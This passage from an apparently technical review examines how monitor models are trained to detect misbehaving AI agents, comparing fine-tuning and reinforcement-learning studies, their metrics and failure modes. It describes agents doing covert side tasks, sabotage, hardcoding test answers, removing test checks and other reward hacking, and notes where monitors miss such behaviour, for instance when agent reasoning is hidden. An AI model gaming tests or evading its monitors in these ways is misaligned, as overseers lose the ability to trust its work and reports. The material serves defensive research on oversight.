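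This measure depends on the threshold as well as on the monitor's skill, so the fall to 0.08 need not mean that skill was lost. A monitor that flags nothing always scores 0, however well it ranks the responses. If the scores of bad and benign responses follow normal distributions with equal spread, each pair of error rates implies an AUROC: about 0.61 for the untrained monitor, 0.63 for the one trained on unsafe code, and 0.75 for the one trained on everything. On that assumption, training on unsafe code did not make the ranking worse.

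These differences are all imprecise. With only 298 test items for gaming in code, the rise from 0.16 to 0.23 has a margin of error of about ±0.14 if the two monitors' errors are independent. The developers repeated the experiment with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, and the same calculation gives 0.10 for the untrained monitor, 0.21 after full training and 0.09 after training on unsafe code. The similar pattern makes the small benefit of full training somewhat more believable.

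Much of the apparent harm therefore comes from a moved threshold. But training still did little to improve detection of gaming, raising the same measure by 0.07, whereas full training on unsafe code raised it from 0.12 to 0.98. A lower threshold would catch more of the gaming, but it would also bring back many false alarms because the AUROC is around 0.75.

Gaming is also hard to detect without fine-tuning. With a simple prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of the gaming responses and flagged 55% of the benign ones, for a score of 0.24 across code and question answering combined. The fully trained 4B monitor scores 0.49 on the same mixture, up from 0.42 before training. Its weak result on gaming in code is probably due partly to the difficulty of the category and partly to the monitor's training.

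### Why the threshold moves

A monitor learns both what misbehaviour looks like and how common it is in its training data. Answering doubtful cases with the more common label lowers the loss (for example, "no" if nine in ten examples are benign). The benchmark's training examples didn't have to come in pairs, so the proportion of misbehaviour may differ between subsets.

The most extreme case came from training on sycophantic answers to questions. The 4B monitor then flagged 64% to 93% of benign responses, depending on the test category, and 66% in the category it was trained on. The 8B monitor trained on the same data flagged 18% in that category. Each result comes from a single run, and the two models differ so much that any one figure is weak evidence.

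Labelled examples in a prompt can also move the threshold. When the developers added a few to GPT-4o-mini's prompt, its overall miss rate fell from 0.36 to 0.18 and its false alarm rate rose from 0.32 to 0.48. One minus the sum of the two rates hardly changed, from 0.32 to 0.34.

Surprisingly, training on the subset of harmful answers to questions helped with detecting gaming in code (0.29 for the 4B model and 0.37 for the 8B model), while training on the unsafe code subset did not, even though unsafe code looks much more like the test data. A monitor trained on insecure programs may start to check code for security holes instead of misbehaviour in general. It would then pass a program that hardcodes the expected answers, because such a program usually has no security hole. *AutoMonitor-Bench* doesn't test this explanation, but Martin and Roger found closely related failures.

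### From cyberattack requests to agent transcripts

Martin and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters on single-token answers. The main training set they used to test transfer consists of synthetic conversations, each with one request and one reply, in which a user asks for help with something related to computer security. The labels mark whether the user is trying to cause harm. The test data are instead transcripts of agents working on cloud configurations or a Linux command line, and some of these agents carried out a side task that nobody had requested.

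Training on the cyberattack conversations recovered 75% of the improvement that came from training monitors directly on agent transcripts. Hypothetically, if the untrained monitor had an AUROC of 0.80 and direct training raised it to 0.92, cyberattack training would raise it to 0.89. Other datasets, including film reviews labelled positive or negative and requests about chemical weapons, transferred less well.

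The "direct" training already involved a change of environment, since its transcripts came from AgentDojo and RogueEval and the test transcripts came from Infrastructure-as-Code and BashBench. A monitor trained on the test environments would probably have scored higher, and the share would then be below 75%. Martin and Roger also chose the learning rate that gave direct training its best score on the agent test set. This biases the comparison the other way, in favour of direct training, and means the test set was not fully held out.

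Training a monitor on short conversations about hacking helps it read an agent's tool calls, though it isn't obvious why. Part of the gain may come from practice at answering in one token without reasoning first. There is some evidence for this from training on film reviews, which improved performance surprisingly much on a METR dataset in which a model covertly works on a maths problem while answering a biology question. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the untrained model's very poor calibration on that dataset, but calibration can't fully explain it because their measures depend only on the order of the scores. Practice with the format would explain it better, though nobody has tested that directly.

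Practice with the format can't explain all of the improvement, because training on film reviews helped less on the agent transcripts than training on cyberattack conversations. The improvement also persisted when the prompt was paraphrased and when the answers changed from "1" and "0" to "yes" and "no". Monitors that reason before answering improved too. After single-token training on cyberattack conversations, the AUROC of the 8B model with reasoning rose from 0.84 to 0.94.

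The researchers also asked models to summarise agent transcripts and checked whether the summaries mentioned the side task. After training on cyberattacks, the model mentioned the side task about as often as before but described it as suspicious more often. Training directly on agent transcripts increased both rates. Cyberattack training may therefore have improved the model's judgement of actions it had already noticed more than its ability to notice them.

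Transfer from cyberattack data to agent transcripts is useful because agent transcripts are expensive. Martin and Roger added increasing amounts of cyberattack data to a fixed set of agent transcripts, using a separate prompt for each dataset. Performance on held-out agent transcripts was still improving when cyberattack examples outnumbered agent examples by 14 to 1. The 95% intervals on this test are about 0.04 wide, so small changes from one mixture to the next could be noise.

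Another experiment used no labels. The model reasoned about each training transcript before scoring it, then trained to give that score as a single token without reasoning. This cycle ran five times, after which the model approached the performance of one trained on the true labels. The method works only to the extent that the model scores more accurately with reasoning than without it. If the model consistently mistakes a certain kind of sabotage for maintenance, every round trains it on that mistake again.

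### When a trained monitor stops following its prompt

The same training caused two failures that an ordinary held-out test would miss. Martin and Roger call them overflowing and sticking.

Overflowing means the monitor applies its rule too broadly. Researchers trained a monitor with a prompt that asked only about cyberattacks, then used the same prompt to show it harmful requests about chemical weapons and misinformation. The correct answer is "no", because these requests aren't cyberattacks, but the monitor began to flag them. It had apparently learned to detect harm in general, which worked just as well in training because all of the harmful examples there were cyberattacks.

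Sticking means the monitor keeps applying its old rule after the prompt changes. Martin and Roger gave the trained monitor conversations about cyberattacks with a new question: "Is the user French?" The model had answered correctly before training, but afterwards it answered "yes" to conversations containing the kinds of harm it had learned to flag, whatever the user's nationality.

Both failures come from the training data. If every example has the same prompt, the prompt doesn't help to predict the label. A monitor that uses the prompt will have the same loss as one that ignores it and recognises cyberattacks, so training doesn't favour the monitor that uses the prompt. Testing on new conversations with the same prompt won't distinguish them either.

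A developer who updates a policy could encounter sticking. Suppose a company trains a monitor to flag any attempt to scan its network, then hires a security team and adds an exception to the prompt for that team's agents. A monitor that sticks to its old rule will keep flagging them. Somewhat unusually, the risk is greatest on data that closely resemble the training data. Martin and Roger saw no sticking on agent transcripts, and they attribute this to how much the transcripts differ from the cyberattack conversations.

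General benchmarks are unlikely to reveal the problem. Qwen3-8B scored 0.854 on a standard test of instruction following before training on 42,000 cyberattack conversations, and 0.856 afterward. The test probably doesn't include conversations about cyberattacks, where the monitor would make errors.

### Training on instructions afterwards

As a remedy, Martin and Roger trained the monitor further on ordinary instructions, where the right answer depends on what the user asks. This largely corrected both failures and only slightly reduced performance on the original classification task. They took about 200,000 requests from a public dataset but replaced its answers, which GPT models had written, with answers from the Qwen model. Training on the GPT answers would also have taught the monitor a new writing style, making any change in its performance harder to interpret.

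The order matters because training averages the loss over the tokens in each batch. A classification example contributes one token to that average, while an ordinary answer contributes about 4,000. If Martin and Roger's 3,000 classification examples are shuffled among the 200,000 instructions in batches of 64, a typical batch contains about one classification example and 63 ordinary answers, which total roughly 252,000 tokens. The classification token then has a weight of about 1 in 252,000, compared with 1 in 64 in a batch that contains only classification examples.

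Shuffling the two datasets together lost much of the benefit of classification training. Doing all the classification training first gave about the same benefit as classification training alone for all three model sizes. Multiplying the classification loss by 125 in the mixed batches also helped. The benefit of the two-stage method lasted better in the 235B model than in the 8B model, but Martin and Roger did only one run with the larger model.

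The two-stage method makes the monitor follow its prompt again, so it can help only if the prompt describes what to look for. *AutoMonitor-Bench* used a general prompt requesting an audit of "safety and integrity". Instruction training might have stopped its monitors from treating every question about code as one about security, but they would still have had to infer what else counts as misbehaviour.

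### Six datasets, left out in turn

Quan and colleagues converted eleven public datasets on reward hacking, with 92,761 rows in total, to a common format so they could train on several sources and test on another using the same question and answer format. Six datasets of free-form responses were ready in time for the experiments. They range from short writing tasks to the long agent runs in TRACE and METR's MALT, the two tool-use sources on which the strongest untrained detectors were less accurate.

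The training experiment left out one of six datasets at a time and fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3.5-4B on the other five. The monitor answered with one token, "YES" or "NO". The table gives averages over three runs with different random seeds, with accuracy measured at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Dataset left out | AUROC before | AUROC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
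| Countdown-Code (arithmetic puzzles with an editable test) | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.760 | 0.967 |
| Jozdien (code and literary questions) | 0.745 | 0.984 | 0.691 | 0.900 |
| Matonski (computations with the answers in a readable file) | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.930 | 0.827 |
| MALT (agent runs) | 0.881 | 0.937 | 0.885 | 0.893 |
| TRACE (coding-agent runs) | 0.716 | 0.742 | 0.576 | 0.567 |
| School of Reward Hacks (short tasks with a flawed metric) | 0.869 | 0.729 | 0.767 | 0.631 |

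The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, and five of the six datasets improved. But the average depends heavily on the Jozdien dataset, where AUROC rose by 0.239. Without it, the mean change is about −0.005. Accuracy rose on only three datasets and fell on the other three. On the Matonski dataset, the ranking improved slightly but accuracy dropped by ten points, again because the threshold had moved.

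The trained monitor was also much more confident when it was wrong. On TRACE, the average −log *p* for the correct answer rose from 0.82 to 3.71. These are the averages for monitors that always give the correct answer a probability of 44% and 2.5%, respectively. A minority of very confident errors can produce the higher average, so the monitor wasn't necessarily wrong most of the time. But confident misses are the worst kind of error for a company that uses the scores to decide which transcripts to review first.

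When Quan and colleagues trained a monitor on all six datasets and tested it on new prompts from the same six, AUROC rose by 0.214, from 0.783 to 0.997. The average gain on datasets left out of training was 0.036. The comparison is rough, because the first figure pools all the datasets and the second averages over them, but most of the gain evidently didn't carry over to datasets left out of training.

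The gain from training disappeared when the form of the task changed. The benchmark also includes multiple-choice questions in which one option is the reward-hacking answer. Training on these gave an AUROC of 0.999 on new multiple-choice questions but lowered the score on free-form responses from 0.783 to 0.492, about chance. Training on free-form responses lowered the multiple-choice score from 0.587 to 0.445.

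### Two datasets that resisted training

Harder data wouldn't explain the drop on School of Reward Hacks, because it wouldn't make a trained monitor worse than an untrained one. A shortage of training data is also an unlikely cause. Excluding this dataset, the largest of the six, left 2,354 training examples. Excluding Jozdien left only slightly more, 2,707, and produced the biggest improvement.

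A shortcut in the prompts is a better candidate explanation. School of Reward Hacks includes almost every task twice, once with a hacking response and once with a clean one, so the task itself doesn't predict the label. Most of the other sources don't do this. When School of Reward Hacks is held out, only 100 of the nearly 3,000 training examples, all from Matonski's dataset, come from a source that pairs every prompt. A monitor can then lower its loss by learning which tasks tend to come with hacks, which doesn't help it on paired data. The monitor tested on Matonski's dataset, which is also paired, had trained on School of Reward Hacks, and its AUROC didn't fall.

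This explanation is only a conjecture, and a monitor trained by reinforcement learning on the same five sources showed no such drop, which is some evidence against it. Researchers could test the explanation by deleting the responses and having the fine-tuned monitor score the tasks alone. If the monitor still predicts the labels in its training sources much better than chance, it is relying on the tasks.

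The problem with TRACE seems to be missing information. The monitors read at most 4,096 tokens, and Quan and colleagues cut the middle out of anything longer. Leaving TRACE out reduced the number of shortened training examples from about 677 to 265. That drop of 412 is almost exactly the number of TRACE runs left out of the training set, so nearly all of them must have been shortened. If the decisive action was in the middle, more training could not have helped the monitors see it. Larger untrained models that read up to 32,000 tokens had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90 on TRACE and MALT together.

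### Comparing the three studies

The two studies disagree partly because they emphasize different metrics. The worst result in *AutoMonitor-Bench* is a miss rate measured at a threshold that had moved, while the implied AUROCs suggest a modest gain from full training. Quan and colleagues report an improvement on five of six datasets by AUROC, but by accuracy the improvement holds on three. If both studies had used the same metric, they would probably have reported similar results, with near-perfect scores on familiar data and small, uneven gains elsewhere.

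Martin and Roger's result is harder to reconcile with the others. The gains that Quan and colleagues measured, 0.036 and 0.214, suggest that roughly a sixth of the improvement carried over to new sources, compared with three-quarters for Martin and Roger. Some of this gap comes from the different baselines. Quan and colleagues' baseline is the gain from the same sources used in the test. Martin and Roger's is the gain from neighbouring environments, which is presumably smaller, so three-quarters of it could still be a small improvement.

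The distance between training and test data also matters, but similarity of subject is a poor measure of it. Training on unsafe code did little to improve detection of gaming in code, while training on conversations about hacking helped with detecting agent sabotage. The prompts may explain more. Martin and Roger's monitor had a new prompt for agent transcripts that described side tasks, sabotage and interference with oversight, and included an instruction to compare what the user requested with what the agent did. This gave the monitor a written rule to apply. The monitors in the other two studies had one general question for every dataset, so they probably relied more on the training examples to learn the rule. An experiment that varied only how detailed the prompt was could test this.

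The base model seems to matter less within the range tested. The two less encouraging studies mainly used models with 4 billion parameters, and Martin and Roger's smallest had 8 billion, but the 8B version in *AutoMonitor-Bench* transferred no better to gaming in code than the 4B version. Much larger models did better. On the six datasets that Quan and colleagues used, two commercial models without fine-tuning, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had average AUROCs of 0.943 and 0.951, compared with 0.895 for the fine-tuned 4B monitor. The commercial models could also reason before answering and read whole transcripts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. It does suggest that a developer who expects unfamiliar data and can afford a stronger model may gain more from using one than from fine-tuning a small model.

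### Induced and natural examples

Researchers induced most of the bad examples in these studies. Martin and Roger gave their agents secret side tasks. *AutoMonitor-Bench* elicited specification gaming by adding cues to ordinary tasks, such as a statement that the system would trust the model's own report on whether its tests had passed. It uses these less natural examples because their labels can be verified, whereas it is often impossible to tell whether a naturally occurring failure was gaming or incompetence.

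If agents that are instructed to misbehave write or act differently from agents that misbehave unprompted, a monitor trained on induced examples might learn to recognise the instructions' effect on the agent's style rather than the misbehaviour itself. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) collects 3,632 trajectories in which agents exploit flaws in command-line tasks. Results on this dataset show that a trained detector can depend heavily on what an agent writes. According to Quan and colleagues, the exploiting agents had instructions to look for such flaws, while the baseline agents did not.

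Itria, Johns and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector on these trajectories. It reached an AUROC of 0.947, about the same as a prompted large language model, at roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost per trajectory. When they removed the agents' written reasoning from its input, its AUROC fell to 0.621. A similar change lowered the AUROC of GPT-5.4, the untrained judge in *Terminal Wrench*, only from 0.947 to 0.917. In both comparisons, explicit mentions of hacking had already been edited out of the reasoning, so the small detector must have relied on subtler features of the agents' writing.

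The drop may overstate the detector's reliance on reasoning. The detector was not trained on transcripts without reasoning, so some of the drop could come from unfamiliar input. Retraining it on actions alone would show how much performance it could recover. AUROC also understates the untrained judge's decline. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the share of exploits the judge caught fell from 62% to 44%.

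The experiment by Quan and colleagues offers some evidence that monitors can learn to detect natural hacks from induced examples. Nobody told the agents in Countdown-Code to cheat, and many of the bad runs in MALT were also unprompted, while the other four sources consist of prompted hacks. Monitors trained on the remaining sources improved on both datasets. But Countdown-Code is an easy test, because its label depends only on whether the agent removed one particular check from a test file, and the untrained model already had an AUROC of 0.969. AUROC fell only on School of Reward Hacks, which is an induced dataset, so whether the hacks were induced or natural doesn't explain where training failed to help.

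Natural examples also differ from one another. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested untrained monitors on hacks that models had learned during reinforcement learning. With the agents' reasoning hidden and a false alarm rate of 2%, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 86% of one model's hacks on a set of coding problems, but only 61% of those by models that had first received character training. Most of the gap arose because the models hacked on different problems. A monitor trained on one model's natural hacks could therefore still encounter considerably different examples when it monitors another model.

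The same effect complicates any comparison between induced and natural training data. An agent instructed to cheat may cheat on every task, while one that learned to cheat in training may do so only on tasks it can't otherwise solve. If a monitor trained on the first agent's transcripts does badly on the second's, the different mix of tasks could be the reason. A fair experiment would train one monitor on induced hacks and another on an equal number of natural hacks of the same tasks, then test both on natural hacks from a model whose transcripts were in neither training set.

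## Experiments that train a monitor by reinforcement learning

Single-token fine-tuning teaches a monitor which verdict to give but not how to reach it. In reinforcement learning, the monitor reasons before it answers and earns a reward when its verdict is right. The little direct evidence on how well the gains carry over to new data comes mainly from two small experiments, one by Martin and Roger and one by Quan and colleagues. Neither experiment's main purpose was to measure the gap between training and held-out scores. More results exist for guard models, which screen chatbot conversations for harmful content, and for models that rate their confidence in their own answers. These tasks are related to monitoring, but the text is usually much shorter than an agent's trajectory.

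### One training step

Martin and Roger used CISPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that caps the weight of any single token in an update. Each training step uses 128 transcripts, and the monitor writes eight responses to each, for a total of 1,024. A response gets a reward of 1 if its score is on the correct side of 50 and 0 otherwise.

For example, when a transcript shows the agent creating an administrator account that nobody requested, three of the monitor's eight responses might be correct, with scores of 85, 70 and 51. The update makes every token in those three responses more likely, including the reasoning, and every token in the five wrong responses less likely.

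The reward does not depend on the quality of the reasoning. The response that ended in 51 may have overlooked the account and mistaken a harmless clean-up of log files for sabotage. If so, training reinforces that mistake as strongly as the correct analysis behind the 85. Over many transcripts, bad reasoning should produce more wrong verdicts and gradually disappear, but only if the training data include cases where it fails. If nearly every agent that cleans up log files in the training data is also a saboteur, the monitor will keep earning rewards for treating clean-ups as evidence of sabotage.

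### Where the reward departs from the target

The reward doesn't depend on how far a score is from the threshold, so a monitor could earn the maximum by giving every bad transcript 51 and every benign one 49. If its scores were three points higher on transcripts from a new source, it would flag all of them. The reward also doesn't train the monitor to rank blatant sabotage above a borderline case, which a company needs if it can review only a few transcripts a day.

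The monitor also learns nothing from a transcript when all eight responses earn the same reward. If each response independently has a probability *a* of being right, this happens with probability *a*⁸ + (1 − *a*)⁸.

| Chance that a response is right | Groups of eight with no learning signal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

Training therefore concentrates on transcripts where the monitor's verdicts vary between samples. The subtlest misbehaviour, which the monitor almost always misses, contributes little to training. Sampling 32 responses instead of eight would reduce the share of wasted groups from 66% to 19% at the 5% level, but would take four times the sampling compute.

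Some developers make this selection on purpose. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which describes a guard model for text, images, video and audio, removes trivial and impossible examples before reinforcement learning so that training focuses on cases near the decision boundary. This saves computation and probably removes some mislabelled examples. But if the model never recognises a certain kind of harm, the filter also removes the examples the model most needs.

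The average reward can also rise while the monitor gets worse at detecting something rare. Suppose 95% of the training transcripts show common kinds of behaviour and 5% show a rare kind of sabotage. If accuracy rises from 93% to 96% on the common kinds and falls from 50% to 20% on the rare one, the average reward still rises from about 0.91 to 0.92. The same can happen when one source of transcripts is small and the others are large.

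### Rewards for stated probabilities

Quan and colleagues used the reward 1 − (*p* − *y*)², which depends on how confident the monitor is. The squared error (*p* − *y*)² is called the Brier score. For a bad transcript, where *y* is 1, the reward is 0.76 if the monitor states a probability of 0.51 and 0.998 if it states 0.95. Moving from 0.49 to 0.51 adds only 0.02 to this reward but raises the binary reward from 0 to 1.

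The Brier reward also favours honest probabilities. If *π* is the true share of bad transcripts among those that look the same to the monitor, the expected reward for answering *p* is 1 − *π*(1 − *p*)² − (1 − *π*)*p*². Its slope with respect to *p* is 2(*π* − *p*), so the expected reward is highest at *p* = *π*. When *π* is 0.7, the average reward is 0.79 for answering 0.7, 0.75 for answering 0.51 and 0.71 for answering 0.99. The binary reward would average 0.7 for all three answers.

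This reward also reduces the problem of wasted groups. If the monitor gives a bad transcript eight wrong scores between 0.05 and 0.45, those scores earn rewards between 0.10 and 0.70, so the monitor still learns that the higher ones were better. The reward is less useful at the top of the scale. Raising a correct score from 0.95 to 0.99 adds only 0.002 to the reward, but at very low false alarm rates the order of such scores determines which transcripts people review.

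Even a perfectly calibrated probability is correct only for the mix of good and bad transcripts in the training data. If a transcript's correct score is 0.7 when half of all transcripts are bad, it is about 0.0002 when only 10 in 100,000 are. The order of the scores stays the same, so the developer can correct for this by changing the threshold.

The fullest test of such a reward is on question answering. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer a question and state its confidence *q* that the answer was right. The reward was 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the confidence. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states *q* = *p*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². A likelier answer therefore has a higher expected reward, so the model can't benefit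 from choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence to avoid the penalty.

A logarithmic penalty would not have this property. An answer that is sure to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0, while an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. This problem doesn't arise for a monitor of agents, because its only answer is a probability.

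Damani and colleagues trained the models on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and two-thirds of the questions were missing at least one relevant paragraph. They tested the models on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. In the table, AUROC measures how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and actual accuracy after sorting the answers into ten bands of confidence.

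| | Accuracy: familiar / new | AUROC: familiar / new | Calibration error: familiar / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.53 / 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.46 |
| Binary reward, confidence from a separate classifier | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.03 / 0.21 |

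Training with the binary reward raised accuracy by 23 points on familiar questions but by less than one point on the new datasets. With the Brier term added, the model's confidence ranked answers almost as well on the new datasets as on familiar ones, but its calibration error was seven times as large. That error was still about half the untrained model's.

The separate classifier most resembles a monitor in this experiment because it reads another model's reasoning and answer and predicts whether the answer is right. Damani and colleagues trained it on labels to make this prediction without reasoning first, and its AUROC dropped by 0.08 on the new datasets. This is mild evidence that reasoning about uncertainty transfers better than learning to give a verdict directly. The comparison is loose because the classifier and the Brier-trained model rated different answers.

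The results probably exaggerate how much a binary reward harms monitors. The model trained only on correctness never had to state a confidence until the test, whereas Martin and Roger's monitor gives a score in every response and learns at least which side of 50 the score should be on. Later work on calibration uses similar rewards. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts the Brier score from a reward for correctness, and *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) uses a reward based only on the Brier score as a baseline for question answering. A developer would learn more from an experiment that trained the same agent monitor once with a binary reward and once with a reward that includes the Brier score, then compared the two on held-out sources.

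### Reading a reward curve

During the first pass over the data, each reward is for a transcript the monitor has not yet trained on. The average reward late in that pass therefore estimates *F*, the score on fresh data of the same kind. Suppose this average is 0.85 under the binary reward, but the monitor puts only 75% of transcripts from a new source on the correct side of 50. Memorising individual transcripts can't explain the difference, so most of it must come from distribution shift.

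From the second pass on, the reward also reflects what the monitor remembers about particular transcripts. A sudden jump in reward at the start of the second pass is a sign of memorisation, because the monitor's general skill can hardly have changed from one step to the next. Passes can be short. Martin and Roger used 3,000 agent transcripts in one fine-tuning experiment. At 128 transcripts per step, a pass through that data would take about 23 steps, so a run of 100 steps would go through it more than four times.

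Small batches make the curve noisy. Quan and colleagues used four transcripts per step. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 across transcripts, the average for one step has a standard error of 0.15. The 20-step moving average they also plot reduces this to about 0.03, which is still too large to reveal a gain of 0.01 or 0.02.

The average reward also depends on which responses it includes. If 80% of transcripts get eight correct verdicts and the rest get four right and four wrong, the average is 0.9. Leaving out the all-correct groups, which provide no learning signal, would reduce it to 0.5. A reward curve calculated this way might hardly move as the monitor improves, because transcripts it always judges correctly drop out of the average.

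Rewards with several parts are even harder to interpret. In *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model to decide whether a text was safe and, if not, which policy it broke. They multiplied the reward for these answers by a format score, which was 1 for a correctly formatted response, 0.5 if the response continued for too long after the reasoning, and 0 if it broke the format. A model that gave correct verdicts but continued for too long could double its reward by shortening the text after its reasoning, with no change in detection. The developer has to plot the reward for the verdict separately to track detection.

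### Results for agent monitors

Martin and Roger trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on their agent transcripts and tested it on the two environments they had held out. It did about as well as a monitor fine-tuned on single-token answers, even though both reasoned before answering in the test and only the one trained by reinforcement learning had done so in training. The best monitor was fine-tuned first and then trained by reinforcement learning. Martin and Roger call their reinforcement learning set-up minimal and don't claim that fine-tuning can replace reinforcement learning.

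The fine-tuned model also started reinforcement learning with a higher reward than the untrained one and stayed ahead throughout the run. Both stages used the same transcripts, so the fine-tuned model had already seen the correct labels, and memorisation may have raised its reward even on the first pass. Its better result on the held-out environments shows that memorisation wasn't the only reason for its lead.

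Fine-tuning may help partly by reducing the number of groups that provide no learning signal. The untrained model detected side tasks in only some of its eight responses, whereas the fine-tuned one detected them in nearly all. If fine-tuning raises the chance of a correct verdict on a hard transcript from 5% to 30%, the share of groups without a signal falls from 66% to 6%. Martin and Roger didn't test this explanation, but it would be easy to count the discarded groups in both runs.

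Quan and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning could avoid the one failure of their fine-tuned monitors, the drop on School of Reward Hacks. They used GRPO, another algorithm that compares each response with the average for its group, and made one pass over 2,352 examples from the other five sources.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on familiar sources (251 examples) | 0.679 | 0.714 |
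| AUROC on School of Reward Hacks (2,046 examples) | 0.862 | 0.879 |
| Readable answers on School of Reward Hacks | 61.3% | 67.5% |

The trained monitor scored higher on the held-out source than on the familiar ones, so its gap was negative. The untrained model already had a similar lead on the held-out source, so the negative gap is weak evidence of how well the training generalised. Training raised the score by 0.035 on the familiar sources and 0.018 on the held-out one. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the experiment had only one run and one held-out source. With 251 examples, an AUROC of about 0.7 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.06.

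The average training reward stayed between about 0.7 and 0.8. A monitor that always answers 50% would get a similar reward, so the reward alone doesn't show whether this monitor could detect anything. Confident mistakes probably kept the reward that low. For example, a monitor that is right 75% of the time and always assigns 95% probability to its verdict gets an average reward of only 0.77.

The experiment shows that a monitor can train on these five sources without losing accuracy in its ranking of School of Reward Hacks, but it doesn't establish that reinforcement learning was the reason. The monitor changed much less than the fine-tuned ones, gaining only 0.035 on familiar sources, and a monitor that learns little has little opportunity to learn a shortcut. A fairer comparison would stop fine-tuning at the same small gain and then test both monitors on School of Reward Hacks.

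### How the answer is read

A monitor that reasons can fail to produce a usable score, for example by running out of tokens before it reaches a verdict. Quan and colleagues gave such responses a neutral score of 0.5 in the test and excluded them from the update in training. The monitor therefore received no direct reward for finishing, but the share of responses with a usable score still rose.

That rise alone could explain the higher AUROC on School of Reward Hacks. The calculation rests on three assumptions: unreadable answers are equally common among bad and benign examples, the monitor ranks 95% of pairs correctly when both scores are readable, and 90.6% of readable scores are on the correct side of 0.5. When only one score in a pair is readable, the ranking is right if that score is on the correct side. When neither is readable, the pair counts as half right. With 61.3% of answers readable,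 the AUROC is 0.862, which matches the untrained monitor's. Raising the readable share to 67.5%, with no change in the quality of the scores, gives 0.883, slightly above the trained monitor's AUROC.

This calculation doesn't prove that the monitor's judgement stayed the same, since the examples whose answers became readable may have been harder or easier than the rest. Comparing the two monitors only on examples where both gave a readable answer would help separate better judgement from better formatting.

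How unreadable answers are counted can reverse the conclusion about whether training improved a monitor. Suppose a monitor gives a readable answer 60% of the time before training and 90% of the time afterwards, while its accuracy on readable answers falls from 90% to 85%. If unreadable answers count as errors, accuracy rises from 54% to 76.5%. If they are excluded, accuracy falls by five points. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the whole system and the second measures only the accuracy of its readable answers.

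Generation settings can have a similar effect. Reinforcement learning needs varied responses, so the model samples its words partly at random in training, whereas tests often use the most likely word at each step. Training might raise the share of correct sampled verdicts on a transcript from 20% to 45% but leave the most likely response wrong. The reward would then more than double with no change in the test result. Scoring the training and held-out transcripts with the same generation settings and the same rule for reading answers removes both problems.

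### Guard models

Li and colleagues trained two open-weight models on a mixture of safety datasets with 167 policies. They first fine-tuned each model on 1,383 examples with written reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. The familiar test uses new examples from four of the training datasets, and the other test uses four datasets with policies the models had not seen. The table shows how accurately the models judged whether a text was safe.

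| Model | Familiar: before | Familiar: after | New: before | New: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3% | 85.7% | 86.9% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.9% | 86.4% | 92.7% | 93.1% |

The gain on new datasets was about 80% of the gain on familiar ones for Qwen2.5-7B and about 16% for Qwen3-8B. Most of Qwen2.5-7B's average gain on new datasets came from HEx-PHI, where its score rose from 77.6% to 97.2%. HEx-PHI contains only harmful requests, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%. On the other three new datasets, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by only 1.4 points on average, and on one of them, OpenAI's moderation dataset, it fell from 87.7% to 83.4%. Some of the apparent generalisation is therefore probably a greater tendency to flag requests.

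Like Martin and Roger, Li and colleagues got better results when they fine-tuned their models before reinforcement learning. Skipping fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 3.4 points across both models and both tests. The fine-tuning examples contained reasoning written by a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so fine-tuning may have helped for a different reason than in the agent experiment.

The same study also compared two versions of the prompt, using the same kind of reward for the verdict in both. One always listed the same policies, and the other varied them from example to example. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on new datasets fell from 92.7% to 91.8% with the fixed list and rose to 93.0% with varied policies. Its ability to name the policy that a text had broken changed much more, falling from 76% to 18% with the fixed list but only to 72% with varied policies. The large drop with the fixed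 list resembles sticking, in which a monitor keeps applying its training rule after the prompt changes. However, the varied prompt also included extra instructions about naming the policy, so the variety may not explain the whole difference.

The written reasoning got worse when training rewarded mainly the verdict. When Qwen3-8B was trained on varied policies but not rewarded for naming the right policy, its responses averaged 1,374 words, and 32% of them mixed English and Chinese. The version trained with all the rewards and the fine-tuning stage averaged 78 words and almost never mixed languages. Worse reasoning would matter even if the verdicts stayed accurate when people use the monitor's explanations to review flagged transcripts.

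*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest report of a high training reward failing to carry over to the test. Its guard model labels a user's request as harmful or harmless and explains why. The researchers fine-tuned the model on most of their data and then used reinforcement learning on the rest. When the harmless requests in the second stage resembled those in the first, the training reward became nearly perfect, but accuracy on harmless requests in the test got worse.

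Groups that provide no learning signal could be part of the explanation. If the fine-tuned model already gets 99% of familiar harmless requests right, all eight answers are correct in about 92% of the groups for those requests, so the model learns nothing from them. Most of the remaining signal comes from harmful requests, which push the model towards flagging more. Huang and colleagues responded by adding harmless datasets that the model had not seen in fine-tuning, and later balanced the categories.

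| Training | Harmless requests correct | Harmful requests correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.0% | 97.8% | 83.4% |
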